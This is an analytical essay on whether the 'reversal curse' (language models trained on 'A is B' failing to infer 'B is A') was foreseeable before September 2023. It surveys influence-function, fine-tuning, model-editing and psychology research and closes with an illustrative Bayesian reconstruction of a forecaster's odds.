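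Li and colleagues blame errors in estimating the curvature and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged. They also point to a more basic problem, which is that a change in a model's weights need not produce a corresponding change in its behavior. They did not test EK-FAC, and they trained only a small set of added weights. But one of the three methods they tested was LiSSA, which EK-FAC had roughly matched in accuracy, so their results are relevant to EK-FAC.

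Tests closer to the setting of Grosse and colleagues have had mixed results. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) applied EK-FAC to one of their queries, using a model with 2.8 billion parameters and only 400 candidate texts. The top-ranked texts matched the query poorly, and repeating the calculation with the same settings sometimes gave different results. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace answers back to training texts, found better results using training data with planted falsehoods. After retraining without the ten texts EK-FAC ranked highest for each entity, the model repeated the falsehoods less often than after retraining without texts chosen by simpler baseline methods.

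In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models with and without the texts that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. High-influence texts were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite Ruis and colleagues' study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which EK-FAC ranked texts supporting a fact among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

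These problems are a good reason to distrust a list of "most influential texts", including the one for George Washington. The test with invented sentences depended much less on the method's accuracy, because the team compared near-identical sentences on a single query, and an error that affected all of them alike would have mostly canceled out. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that a text can score highly because it shares some incidental feature with the query, and the comparison with the bare name tests for one such feature.

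An error that affected only the flipped sentences would be more serious, and learning through the omitted weights or through nonlinear changes could cause one. The fine-tuning experiments of September 2023 found no sign of reverse learning by any route, but those results were not available in August.

### Which claims the study supported

Grosse and colleagues provide only indirect evidence for claim 1, that recall is worse in reverse, because they did not measure how accurately models answer reversed questions.

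The influence-function study gives much better evidence for claim 2. ROME's edits may have failed to carry over to the reverse direction only because of ROME's design. An influence function uses the gradient of the ordinary training loss in all the feed-forward layers, so it comes much closer to what happens when a model learns from text. The study still found that a sentence in one order helps far more with a question in the same order than with one in the reverse order.

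The comparison with the bare name is evidence for claim 3, that the right answer becomes no more probable than a random one. No earlier published test of a large autoregressive model had addressed this claim so directly. The comparison made claim 3 considerably more likely but didn't settle it, because the evidence consists of two invented facts and an approximation.

The study also bears on claim 4, where the local nature of the estimate matters less than it might seem. Claim 4 would most plausibly be false if a model trained on so many facts in both orders that it learned to store new ones symmetrically. The four models had already been trained on a vast amount of ordinary text when the team measured influences. If they had learned to store facts symmetrically, the gradient of "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" should have pointed toward the right answer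 to the reverse question, but as far as the team could measure, it did not.

To a first approximation, the influences of separate texts add up, so thirty paraphrases with zero influence each would not help either. It remained uncertain whether many repetitions could rearrange a model's representations, as in the example with two weights, or whether much larger models would behave differently.

### Six weeks' notice

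Berglund and colleagues describe the study as contemporary with their own and complementary to it. They fine-tuned models on invented facts, while Grosse and colleagues examined pretrained models and included translation. The influence study relied on a series of approximations and on models that outsiders could not test. Berglund and colleagues also say that its results would lead one to predict that a model trained on a fact in one direction would not generalize to the other, and that their first experiment confirmed a closely related prediction.

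The two groups were not entirely independent. Grosse and colleagues thank Owain Evans, senior author on the reversal paper, for feedback on their manuscript, and Berglund and colleagues thank Roger Grosse for comments on theirs. We can't tell from this who knew what when, but the contact weakens any argument that rests on two separate groups having the same idea. It does not weaken the evidence much, because the two methods have little in common and could easily have given different results.

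The study's publication date matters more for judging a forecaster than who had talked to whom. Anyone could read the study from 7 August 2023, so it counts as advance evidence for a forecast made in the following six weeks. But it was close to a first observation of the failure, so a forecaster who relied on it deserves credit mainly for trusting the estimates and seeing that they implied wrong answers. The study can't show that the failure was foreseeable in 2022, and Grosse and colleagues called the result surprising.

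The study's abstract and list of main findings both include the effect of word order, but Anthropic's own summary, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (8 August 2023), leaves it out. The summary presents the growth of abstraction with model size as perhaps the most striking trend. A forecaster who read only the summary would have had more reason to expect large models to reverse facts than to expect them to fail.

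## What gave reason to expect that models would learn the reverse?

In the summer of 2023, one of several public reasons to expect that models would learn the reverse was that larger models generalized more abstractly. Fine-tuned models had also begun to use training facts that their prompts never mentioned, and some had learned which kinds of training text to rely on. People, whose writing the models imitate, easily reverse a fact like Tereshkova's. Berglund and colleagues call this step so basic that it seems trivial.

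### Learning to learn from text

A writer who has said that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space may begin a later sentence with "As the first woman in space, Valentina Tereshkova". Berglund and colleagues give a formal statement of this tendency to repeat facts in the other order. Let D be the distribution of the training text, and let n = d stand for a sentence that gives a name and then a description. Let n′ and d′ be a name and a description that each occur in D, but paired at random. The claim is that if n = d occurs in D, then

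P_D(d = n) > P_D(d′ = n′)

They offer no counts to support this, but it requires only that writers restate real facts more often than they assert random pairings.

A model that used this regularity would predict text better. Suppose one in five facts stated with the name first later appears with the description first. If the model then gives the right name a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.0001, it gains ln 5,000, or about 8.5, in log-probability each time. Averaged over all facts, the gain is about 1.7 per fact.

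This is an argument about meta-learning, in which training changes how a model responds to later training. After a model has been trained on enough facts stated in both orders, training it on a new "A is B" should by itself make "B is A" more probable. If the argument is right, claims 3 and 4 are false for any model trained on enough ordinary text.

Many sentences of the form "A is B" cannot be reversed. "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'" can be, because it states an identity, but "Socrates is mortal" only gives Socrates a property. A model that did not reverse "A is B" sentences might only be following English usage.

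That would explain a small increase in the probability of the reverse, but not the absence of any increase. Even if only one "is" sentence in ten stated an identity, a good predictor should still raise the probability of the reverse somewhat. Sentences that state a property also give some evidence for the reverse. After reading "Socrates is a philosopher", a good predictor should find "Socrates" a better completion of "One famous philosopher was" than a random name. Berglund and colleagues also intended each of their descriptions to fit exactly one person.

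Their comparison of log-probabilities could have detected a modest rise but showed none. They got the same result from prompt tuning, which trains a set of input vectors placed before the text and leaves the model's weights unchanged. After training on 30 wordings of a single fact, Llama-1 7B predicted the reversed fact no better than it predicted the same ending after an unrelated opening.

Berglund and colleagues also mention the possibility that a model might infer "B is A" without producing it, because it learns to predict what people would write rather than what is true. But the inequality above is about what people write, so a model that didn't use the inference in its predictions would still predict text badly.

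A more serious weakness of the argument is that the two orders often occur in the same document. When a model reaches the second sentence about Tereshkova, the first is still in context, and models reverse facts in context almost perfectly. Training on such documents therefore teaches a model to use the earlier sentence, but does little to make it store the fact in a form it can reverse later.

The incentive to learn the reverse comes from facts that appear in one order in one document and in the opposite order in another. An update on the first document would have to prepare the model for the second, which might come many thousands of updates later, and the gradient does not reflect that later benefit. A forecaster who noticed this in 2022 could have discounted the argument heavily, unless there was evidence that gradient descent can produce learning to learn across documents anyway.

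### Definitions with a reliable label

Evidence suggesting that models would learn the reverse was public by June 2023. *Out-of-context Meta-learning in Large Language Models*, a workshop paper, reported that models more readily absorb text that looks useful, such as true statements or text from authoritative sources. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave a full account in October, in *Meta- (Out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks*.

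The researchers started with questions and answers about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random strings, so that a question about Cleopatra might read "When was xyz born?". Separate documents defined the strings, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a meaningless tag. One tag always came before correct definitions, and another always came before false ones, which named a person who did not fit the answers. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open autoregressive model with 2.8 billion parameters, on this mixture.

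In a second stage, they trained the model on definitions of new strings, with no questions about them. All these definitions were correct, and half carried each tag. When they then asked the model about the new strings, it did better on those whose definitions carried the reliable tag. During training it had predicted both kinds of definition equally well, and nothing in the second stage marked one tag as better, so the first stage had changed how much the model learned from a definition.

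This is learning to learn, and it happened even though the loss on a definition contains no term for later questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage moves the model to a point where training on a reliable definition and training on the questions about it change the weights in similar directions. In a later version of the paper, they found that the gradients were more closely aligned for the reliable tag, even before the model had trained on the new definitions, but they could not establish why.

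A forecaster who knew of this work had good reason to take the learning-to-learn argument seriously. A fairly small model had learned to favor a tag from about 1,000 correctly defined strings, so a much larger one might learn from billions of sentences that facts can be stated in either order. Kassner and colleagues had already seen BERT learn something like this, though with masked training.

However, the definitions put the string before the name, and the questions also started from the string. The reliable tag strengthened the connection from "xyz" to "Cleopatra" that next-token training was already building. Reversal requires learning a separate connection, from "Cleopatra" to "xyz", and a forecaster could have drawn this distinction in June.

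The October version, which came too late for a forecaster to use, tested all six orders of tag, string and name. When the team asked the model whom a string stood for, the difference between the tags disappeared in both stages whenever the string came after the name, so the experiment that best supported learning to learn also showed the reversal curse. The results on other questions were less clear, because there was an apparent effect in one of these orders, though the team thought it might have a different cause.

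Berglund and colleagues tested whether examples could teach reversal, first with thirty invented people described in both orders and then on a larger scale in their third experiment, which used 1,100 questions with prescribed answers. For 1,000 of these questions, the training set contained both the instruction on how to answer and an example of the question followed by its answer. Models trained on instructions that put the answer first therefore saw 1,000 examples of reversing the order, but they still failed on the remaining 100 questions.

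### Chatbots that existed only in descriptions

On 1 September 2023, twenty days before the cut-off, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues reported further evidence of out-of-context inference in *Taken out of context*. They invented seven chatbots and fine-tuned models on descriptions of them, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German". The training set contained no examples of the chatbots' replies. The team then gave the model a chatbot's name and a question, and counted the answer as correct if it matched the description. For example, the model had to reply in German as Pangolin and give a country's international calling code as Aardvark.

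At first this failed. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the largest GPT-3 scored at most 6%, up from 2% before training, a difference the team attributed to noise in the scoring. They then had ChatGPT reword each description in 300 ways, and the score rose to 17%. Adding demonstrations by three other chatbots raised it to 37% on one prompt format and 42% on another.

In a harder test, the prompt mentioned only "Latent's AI assistant", so the model had to combine two documents, one saying that Latent had released Pangolin and another saying what Pangolin does. The best average score was 9%, from Llama-1 13B. But with one prompt format, GPT-3 models answered most of the Pangolin questions in German, which is hard to explain unless they had combined the two documents.

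In another experiment, similar to the work on tags, two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of them, the training set also showed which source was right. When TechNews was right 75% of the time, GPT-3 gave its description for 92% of the remaining chatbots, and when TechNews was right at least 90% of the time, GPT-3 nearly always did. The model only had to recall a description, not act on it.

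These results encouraged the view that models fail to generalize because their training data is too uniform. GPT-3 had learned almost nothing it could use from identical copies, and varying the wording had fixed much of this problem. If a model could not reverse a fact after reading one sentence, one might reasonably have predicted that thirty paraphrases would help.

But every success was in the forward direction, from Pangolin or its maker to what the chatbot does. The improvement from paraphrasing is also hard to interpret, because some paraphrases put the task before the name, as in "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". If these paraphrases contributed, the model improved partly because it had read the facts in both orders. The team did not know why paraphrasing worked.

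The same paper also reports the reversal failure, in its list of limitations. A model fine-tuned on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not predict his name after "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". The team called this the Curse of Reversal, said that training on a = b does not raise the probability of b = a, and recommended shuffling the order of items in training data. The passage gives no figures, but it is the one that bears most directly on reversal, and anyone who cited *Taken out of context* in September as a reason to expect reversal had missed it.

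### Failures that larger models overcame

Many researchers expected larger models to do things that smaller ones could not, and the chatbot experiments provide two documented cases. The table shows how often four sizes of GPT-3 behaved as described, after training on paraphrases and demonstrations:

| Parameters | Repeat a fixed sentence | Give the calling code | Give the opposite adjective | Average of all seven chatbots |
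|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 60% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 1.3 billion | 80% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| 6.7 billion | 90% | 40% | 40% | 29% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 60% | 70% | 37% |

Nearly all of the two smaller models' average score came from the chatbot that answers everything with the same sentence. They never gave a calling code or an opposite, while the largest model usually did. A small model's score of zero was therefore poor evidence that a large model would also score zero, and a forecaster who had seen a small model fail to reverse a fact should have hesitated before predicting that GPT-4 would fail too.

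However, small models were also worse at the tasks when the description was in the prompt, so part of this improvement may have come from larger models being better at naming an opposite, not from being better at using a fact from training. Small models don't lack a comparable skill for reversal, since even the smallest GPT-3 could reverse a statement in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues showed this later, but anyone with access to the model could have checked it beforehand.

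The models' log-probabilities also show no sign that the ability was slowly emerging. Averaged over three runs, the correct name scored about 0.5 lower than a random one at 350 million parameters, 0.6 lower at 1.3 billion, 0.8 lower at 6.7 billion and 0.2 lower at 175 billion. Although the largest model has 500 times as many parameters as the smallest, the differences between sizes are small compared with those between runs, so they don't show a trend.

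The best evidence on this point before the cut-off was Grosse and colleagues' finding that sensitivity to word order persisted in models of up to 52 billion parameters. Without that study, the record of larger models would have been a fair reason to doubt claim 4 and a weaker reason to doubt claim 3, which could be true of the models of 2023 even if it were false of some later model.

### Word pairs and lists

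The failure surprised most readers, probably because people can reverse facts. Psychologists have studied a simple version of this ability for decades. In a typical experiment, people study pairs of unrelated words, such as "candle" and "river", and then have to recall one word when given the other. They do about equally well in both directions.

In 1962 Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz argued from such findings for associative symmetry, the idea that memory holds a pair as a single unit that either word can bring back. On the rival view, people form two separate links, one in each direction, which happen to be about equally strong. The same question arises about how a model stores a fact.

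Equal average recall in both directions doesn't show whether people remember a pair as one unit or as two independent links. If people recall 60% of pairs in each direction, the same 60% should succeed both ways if each pair is one unit, but only 36% should if the links are independent. In *Associative symmetry and memory theory* (2002), Michael Kahana therefore tested people twice on the same pairs, sometimes in the same direction and sometimes in opposite ones. According to Caplan et al. (2006), success in one direction predicts success in the other nearly as well as it predicts success on a repeat of the same test.

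It is not settled whether people store a word pair as a single unit. Aenugu and Huber warn that differences between people and between word pairs can make recall look symmetric, since someone with a good memory will do well on both the forward and backward tests. *The effect of semantic relatedness on associative asymmetry in memory* found that for words related in meaning, the forward and backward links can change separately. But nobody doubts that people who study such pairs can recall them backward.

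For longer sequences, however, Kahana and Caplan (2002), in *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists*, found that people recalled better in the forward direction, even with as few as three words. Most people also find it much harder to recite the alphabet backward than forward. Still, Berglund and colleagues knew of no effect in people as strong as the one in their models, which showed no backward learning at all.

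A model processes each training sentence in order, so the sentence resembles a list more than a word pair. In Kahana's experiment, the two words appeared side by side, so participants could practice recalling either one from the other. This is closer to how BERT trains than to how GPT-3 does. In the forum discussion after the paper came out, one reader argued that no one could rule out that human brains practice both directions, while a member of the research team guessed that people also learn in one direction. Neither could point to evidence that would settle the question.

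### Monkeys, baboons and pigeons

Animals often fail to reverse a learned association, which people do easily. In the standard test, researchers train an animal to choose B1 when it sees A1 and B2 when it sees A2, then show it B1 and check whether it chooses A1. In 1982 Murray Sidman and colleagues found that people passed under conditions in which monkeys and baboons did not. Researchers have reported similar trouble in bees, pigeons and chimpanzees. Even Ai, a chimpanzee famous for her use of symbols, at first needed training in both directions.

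An animal might know the reverse and still fail such a test because it lacks motivation or finds the task confusing. Timo van Kerkoerle and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by measuring brain activity. Their study first appeared as a preprint in March 2023 and later as *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*. In their first experiment, 31 people and two macaques spent three days watching and hearing four pairs of pictures and speech sounds, each pair always in the same order. They were then presented with some mismatched pairs in a brain scanner. People's brains showed a surprise response to a mismatch whether the pair came in the familiar order or in reverse. Across the study, the monkeys' brains showed this response only in the familiar order.

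The journal's editors judged the human evidence solid but the macaque evidence necessarily incomplete, partly because the two species learn differently and live such different lives. The study also had only two monkeys. Animals don't always fail completely at learning the reverse. In *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)*, baboons chose correctly 54.1% of the time when reversed pairs matched their training and 45.6% when the pairs conflicted with it, where chance was 50%. They also learned the matching pairs faster. Berglund and colleagues looked for this kind of slight backward learning in GPT-3 and did not find it.

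None of these experiments shows what a gradient update does to a transformer, so they should change a forecast only a little. The human results show that some learners acquire both directions, which was never in doubt. The animal results are slightly more useful because they show that a learner can reliably learn to go from A to B while learning little or nothing about going from B to A. A forecaster should therefore not have assumed that any competent learner automatically learns the reverse.

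A language model can imitate a person who knows a fact only if the model can retrieve the fact itself. So imitating the writing of people who can reverse facts does not by itself justify comparing models with people. A commenter on the forum pointed out that the reversal curse counts against the idea that a language model simply simulates people.

The pigeon experiments contain a closer parallel. *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training* (2025) recounts Frank and Wasserman's finding that pigeons were more likely to reverse an association if they had also learned to match each picture with itself. Ma and colleagues later found that identity statements, which also pair a thing with itself, helped their language model to reverse facts. Nobody has shown that the two effects share a cause. But the pigeon results gave reason to think that a learner's failure to reverse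 might depend on what else it had practiced, and so to be less sure of claim 4 than of claim 3.

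## Did anyone draw the conclusion before September 2023?

No known dated, explicit prediction from before August 2023 says that training in one order would leave the reverse question at chance (claim 3), or that larger models and more varied data would not help (claim 4). In the last weeks before the cut-off, Grosse and colleagues in August and *Taken Out of Context* on 1 September came closest, but they were reporting experiments. A few people had come near the idea earlier, and many more said afterwards that they had expected the result.

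### Remarks about edited facts

The closest thing to a prediction came from the person who ran the informal ROME tests, in which edits had no effect on prompts that left out the subject. In late 2022, they suggested that what people see as one fact may be several facts for a transformer, because of its directional nature, and that bidirectional models might be different.

This was a good guess. Nanda gave much the same account of separate lookups the following September, and later experiments with BERT and GLM supported the remark about bidirectional models. But the author was writing about how a model stores facts. They did not say that training on a sentence writes only one of the separate facts, which they would also have needed to predict claim 3. Instead, they mentioned another possible cause, that ROME works like brain surgery and may leave a model inconsistent.

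The author published the post partly because many people in the AI safety community were surprised to hear of ROME's limits. One reader replied that the post had significantly changed their mind about how good the edits were. So in late 2022, even claim 2, applied only to edits, was new to many people who followed this research closely. The author also said that most of the results might seem obvious in hindsight.

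Meng and colleagues, who developed the best-known editing method, heard about these limits from the author and discussed direction near the end of a video interview with Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine-learning papers on YouTube. The interview was online by November 2022, when the Lifeboat Foundation reposted it as *ROME* (2022). The team therefore knew about the problem almost a year before the cut-off, but they drew no conclusion from it about ordinary training in their revised paper.

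One forum user, voyantvoid, wrote that the "Curse of Reversal" seemed to match the one-way ROME edits. *Taken Out of Context* used that name, while the later paper used "Reversal Curse", so the comment may date from the three weeks between them. Either way, it came after the first report of the failure.

### Marcus's argument of 1998

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, called the reversal curse shocking but, given the history, unsurprising. He described it as an error that "has endured for decades". He has argued since the 1990s that neural networks fail to apply general rules to new cases, and the reversal curse looks like an example.

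Marcus made the original argument in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998) and developed it in a 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*. He observed that people extend universal relationships to things they have never encountered. Someone who hears "if glork then frum", and then "glork", can infer "frum" without knowing what either word means. He argued that the networks popular at the time could not learn to extend such relationships outside their "training space", and that an architecture with symbol manipulation might avoid the problem.

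"If A is B, then B is A" is a universal relationship as long as "is" states an identity, and Uriah Hawthorne is an unfamiliar instance of it. Read this way, the argument supports the hardest part of claim 4. A network could see any number of facts in both orders and still not apply the rule to a new pair. This happened to the models that Berglund and colleagues, and later Coda-Forno and colleagues, trained. Little else written before 2023 gave such a general reason to expect that such examples would not help.

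The original definition fits the case less well. The training space is the space spanned by the values that a network's input units took during training. If a network reads numbers in binary and the last digit was always 0 in training, a number ending in 1 is outside the space. But the reverse question about Hawthorne consists of ordinary words that GPT-3 had read many times, so on a strict reading it lies inside the space and the argument does not apply.

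In a later article, *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus describes the argument he has made since 1998 as one about the training distribution, within which networks can generalize. This version fits the reversal curse better but is vaguer, since one can explain almost any failure afterward by saying that the question lay outside the distribution.

The 1998 argument also gives no reason why models would learn to reverse facts in the prompt but not facts from training, and a forecaster needed one to predict the reversal curse. GPT-3 reversed statements about invented people almost perfectly when they were in the prompt, although these were unfamiliar instances too. Both kinds of reversal could be considered inside the training distribution, because ordinary text contains countless examples of writers restating a sentence and countless facts that appear in both orders.

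Marcus's summary of the result also has the example backward. He complains of a system that knows Tom is Mary Lee's son but can't work out that Mary Lee is Tom's mother, whereas GPT-4 named the mother easily and failed to name the son. The slip doesn't harm his general point about logic, because that point gives no reason to expect trouble in one direction rather than the other. He wrote that he wished he had thought of writing the paper himself, and he had held the broad argument for 25 years without deriving this test from it.

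An even older argument resembles the reversal curse but concerns a different problem. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", and that nothing in the design of a neural network guarantees this. Those sentences make different claims, and the second may be false even if the first is true. The reversal curse concerns a single fact that a model can recall when prompted with one of the two things it relates, but not when prompted with the other.

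Like Marcus, Language Log drew a lesson about symbols, calling the result one of the clearest recent arguments for "neuro-symbolic AI", which combines neural networks with explicit rules. The remedies that worked in later experiments don't support that lesson, since they changed the training objective or the training text without adding symbolic components.

### Several discoveries in one summer

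In the discussion of the forum post by Berglund and colleagues, Owain Evans wrote that three concurrent projects had independently discovered the reversal curse in some form. He meant his own team's work on out-of-context inference, the experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, and the influence-function study. He also called the effect a basic result "once you start exploring this space".

At least four groups found the effect at about the same time, counting Allen-Zhu and Li, whose work appeared a few days after the cut-off. The groups worked mostly independently, although Evans had commented on the influence-function manuscript. The timing suggests that the failure was easy to find for anyone who trained a model on invented facts and tested both orders. It is much weaker evidence that the failure was easy to predict, because the groups found it by running experiments.

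Nobody had reported the failure in the three years since GPT-3, which is odd if it was so easy to find. A member of the research team suggested on the forum that it did not seem to hold models back much, "as indicated by the fact that people hadn't noticed it until now". Another commenter suggested that when people often ask a question, the training text probably contains the fact in the order the question needs, so the model can learn that order directly. Questions that nobody asks don't end up in benchmarks either. For example, few people are interested in Mary Lee Pfeiffer for her own sake, so nobody had checked whether models could name her son.

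Evans largely accepted this for benchmarks that people write for people. He added that a model doing scientific research might need recent or underrated facts, which may not be well represented in the training text.

Individual users ran into the problem without recognizing it. One reader had asked ChatGPT what work won Ed Witten a Fields Medal in 1990, and it answered that he had never won one. When the reader asked who won the medal in 1990, it included Witten in its answer. This confused the reader, who saw that it was part of a wider pattern only after reading the paper. Chatbots often gave wrong answers in 2023, and a single wrong answer can have many causes.

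### What readers said afterwards

Like Nanda, other readers commenting on the same forum post by Berglund and colleagues found the result unsurprising. One had thought on seeing the title that it seemed "pretty obvious". Another had been wondering about the phenomenon since the ROME paper mentioned it. A third claimed to have noticed it some time ago, which nobody can verify, and to be glad that AI developers had not, since helping them might be dangerous.

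The reader who mentioned ROME has the most believable claim, because the revised ROME paper does say that edits are directional. But the reader had only wondered about the failure, not predicted it, and the rest of the comment does not fit claim 4. The reader compared models to children, who by this account do not automatically infer "B is A" before about age seven, and suggested treating GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 as increasing in developmental age. The comparison implies that larger models would outgrow the failure.

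Other readers had expected models to succeed. One replied to the "pretty obvious" comment that they would have confidently predicted the opposite for the largest models. This reader had assumed that training compresses text into abstractions, so a model would store the link between Tom Cruise and his mother in a form it could express in many different ways.

Evans replied that he had talked to a number of AI researchers before publishing and that many of them were surprised. This is better evidence about expert opinion than the comments, since it does not depend on who chose to comment. But he gave no numbers and did not say whether he had asked the researchers to guess before telling them the result. Authors also have some interest in their results being surprising.

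The user Dweomite objected strongly to the paper's description of the result as a failure of logical deduction, because many sentences with "is" do not state an identity. Dweomite still wrote that, if asked beforehand, they would probably have guessed that models could reverse facts like the ones in the paper, even though their objection gave them a reason to call the result unsurprising.

Another user, Max H, doubted claim 4 even after seeing the result. Max H predicted that order would matter less, and maybe not at all, if the facts were part of a model's original training instead of its fine-tuning. Max H limited this prediction to very strong models, from about GPT-3 upward. Max H also expected, less confidently, that fine-tuning would give a different result in a much weaker model.

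Evans pointed out that his team had already fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters, and it failed like the others. He cited the influence-function study and the celebrity questions as evidence about original training, and said the team expected the same result from training a model from scratch with their data included. The evidence so far favors Evans. The model that Coda-Forno and colleagues trained from scratch failed on the held-out reversals, though it was much weaker than the models Max H had in mind. Claim 4 can't have been obvious in advance if a well-informed reader could still doubt it after reading the paper.

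### Hindsight bias

People tend to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with a passage about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Participants judged how likely each of four endings had been. Those who did not know the ending gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it about 57%. Other groups read that the war had ended differently and rated that ending as more likely, so the effect did not come from evidence in the passage for a British victory. In follow-up experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending, and the bias persisted.

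Everyone who commented on the reversal paper already knew the result, like the participants who knew the ending. Suppose 20 of 100 readers would have predicted the failure, and all 20 call it unsurprising. If hindsight leads a quarter of the other 80 to do the same, 40 readers will call it unsurprising, though half of them would not have predicted it. Someone who counted the comments would think the failure twice as foreseeable as it was.

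Hindsight bias makes people less likely to admit that they would have been wrong, so those admissions deserve more weight. Dweomite and the reader who would have "confidently predicted" the opposite both knew the answer and still said that they would have missed it. But people who find a result obvious may not comment at all, and nobody knows how many of them there were.

Plausible reasons are also easy to find for either outcome, as two commenters showed when they predicted how people would do on the celebrity questions. jefftk expected people to show the same gap as GPT-4, because they file the information under the celebrity and not under the parent. Caspar Oesterheld expected the opposite, because many people can recognize an obscure name that they could not produce. If GPT-3 had passed the reversal test, readers could have called that obvious too, arguing that writers often restate facts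 in both orders.

Some of the reasons people gave for not being surprised were also wrong. Readers on another site thought the failure was natural because language models aren't programmed with logic. If that were the reason, models would also fail when the fact is in the prompt, but they succeed. Nanda's reason, which rests largely on research from before the cut-off, holds up much better.

Publication does not show how surprising the result was either. Berglund and colleagues called it "a surprising failure of generalization" in the first sentence of their abstract and presented it as a poster at ICLR 2024, a major machine-learning conference. Acceptance implies that the reviewers thought the finding worth publishing, but a finding can be new and useful without being unexpected. The reviewers also already knew the result when they judged it.

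The lack of an earlier prediction is only modest evidence that the failure was hard to foresee. Researchers seldom publish forecasts about experiments that nobody has proposed, and no one seems to have published the opposite prediction either. Before the summer of 2023, hardly anyone had asked whether a model trained on a fact in one order could answer questions that required it in the other order. An expert asked this in 2022 might have answered correctly after a few minutes' thought.

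## How likely should a careful forecaster have thought the failure?

Suppose someone had asked a careful forecaster in October 2022 about a GPT-type model that learns a fact in one order and can recall it in that order. If the question is reversed, will the right answer be no more probable than a random one? Answering yes means predicting claim 3. Nobody recorded such a forecast, so all the probabilities and ratios in this reconstruction are illustrative. They can still show how far the evidence should have moved a forecaster and which judgments the answer depends on.

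### Three dates

The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

For October 2022, when the limits of ROME's edits were not yet public, 20% seems a reasonable starting probability for claim 3. The training loss did not directly reward learning the reverse, and feed-forward layers seemed to look facts up in one direction. But BERT had completed held-out reversals, and larger models had often succeeded where smaller ones failed. Claim 3 is also a much stronger prediction than claim 1, that recall is worse in reverse.

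By January 2023 the forecaster could have read that edited facts did not carry over to the reverse question. If this result was 2.5 times as probable with claim 3 true as with it false, the odds rise to 0.625, a probability of 38%. That ratio is generous, because only the edited model's unchanged answers about Paris were evidence about ordinary training. A ratio of 1.5 gives only 27%.

The influence-function study of 7 August 2023 deserves a higher ratio because it came much closer to testing ordinary training. A cautious reader might put it no higher than about 4, since the study relied on approximations and used two invented facts.

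| Date | New evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability of claim 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | None | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| January 2023 | Edited facts did not reverse | 2.5 | 0.625 | 38% |
| Mid-August 2023 | Influence study, treated as independent of the editing evidence | 4 | 2.5 | 71% |
| Mid-August 2023 | Influence study, allowing for a shared cause | 2 | 1.25 | 56% |

A fair forecaster would also have counted evidence against claim 3, such as the June 2023 report that fine-tuned models can learn which kinds of text to absorb. Giving that report a likelihood ratio of 0.7 would lower the 56% to 47%. So in the second half of August 2023, a forecaster with these inputs should have thought claim 3 about as likely as not. From 1 September, anyone who had read the limitations section of *Taken Out of Context* already knew of the failure.

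### Why the second ratio shrinks

Multiplying 2.5 by 4 assumes that the editing results and the influence study's findings are independent once we know whether claim 3 is true. But both lines of work dealt with the model's feed-forward layers. If those layers store facts in only one direction while the model learns the reverse through its attention weights or token vectors, both teams would get a one-way result even though claim 3 was false.

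A calculation shows how much this matters. If claim 3 is true, the feed-forward layers must be one-way. Suppose that if it is false, there is still a 20% chance that they are. Suppose also that one-way layers produce the editing results 80% of the time and other layers 20% of the time. The editing results then have a probability of 0.8 if claim 3 is true and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 if it is false, which gives the ratio of 2.5. For the influence results, suppose the two rates are 80% and 5%. On their own, these results then have a probability of 0.8 if claim 3 is true and 0.2 if it is false, a ratio of 4.

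But the forecaster has already seen the editing results. If claim 3 is false, those results raise the chance of one-way layers from 20% to 0.16/0.32, or 50%. The influence results then have a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425 even if claim 3 is false, and the ratio falls from 4 to about 1.9. Some reduction is hard to avoid, though different inputs would change its size.

### Which input matters most

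Doubling the prior odds changes the result as much as doubling either ratio, so an input matters more when reasonable people could differ more widely about it. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at a prior of 20% and ratios of 2.5 and 2.

| Input | Range | Probability of claim 3 in mid-August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 5% to 50% | 21% to 83% |
| Ratio for the editing evidence | 1 to 4 | 33% to 67% |
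| Ratio for the influence study | 1 to 6 | 38% to 79% |

The forecast depends most on the prior, which varies widely here, as people's expectations did. Someone who started at 5% should still have expected some reverse learning after reading the influence study. Someone who had worked through the algebra of the loss, and trusted it enough to start at 50%, would have reached 71% by January 2023 without that study.

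### Claim 4

Claim 4 adds three conditions to claim 3 (larger models, many paraphrases, and training examples in both orders), so it is less probable unless the forecaster is certain that the failure persists under all three. If they give each condition a probability of 80%, assuming that claim 3 and the earlier conditions hold, then claim 4 is 0.8³, or 51%, as probable as claim 3. Its probability is therefore 10% in October 2022 and 20% in January 2023.

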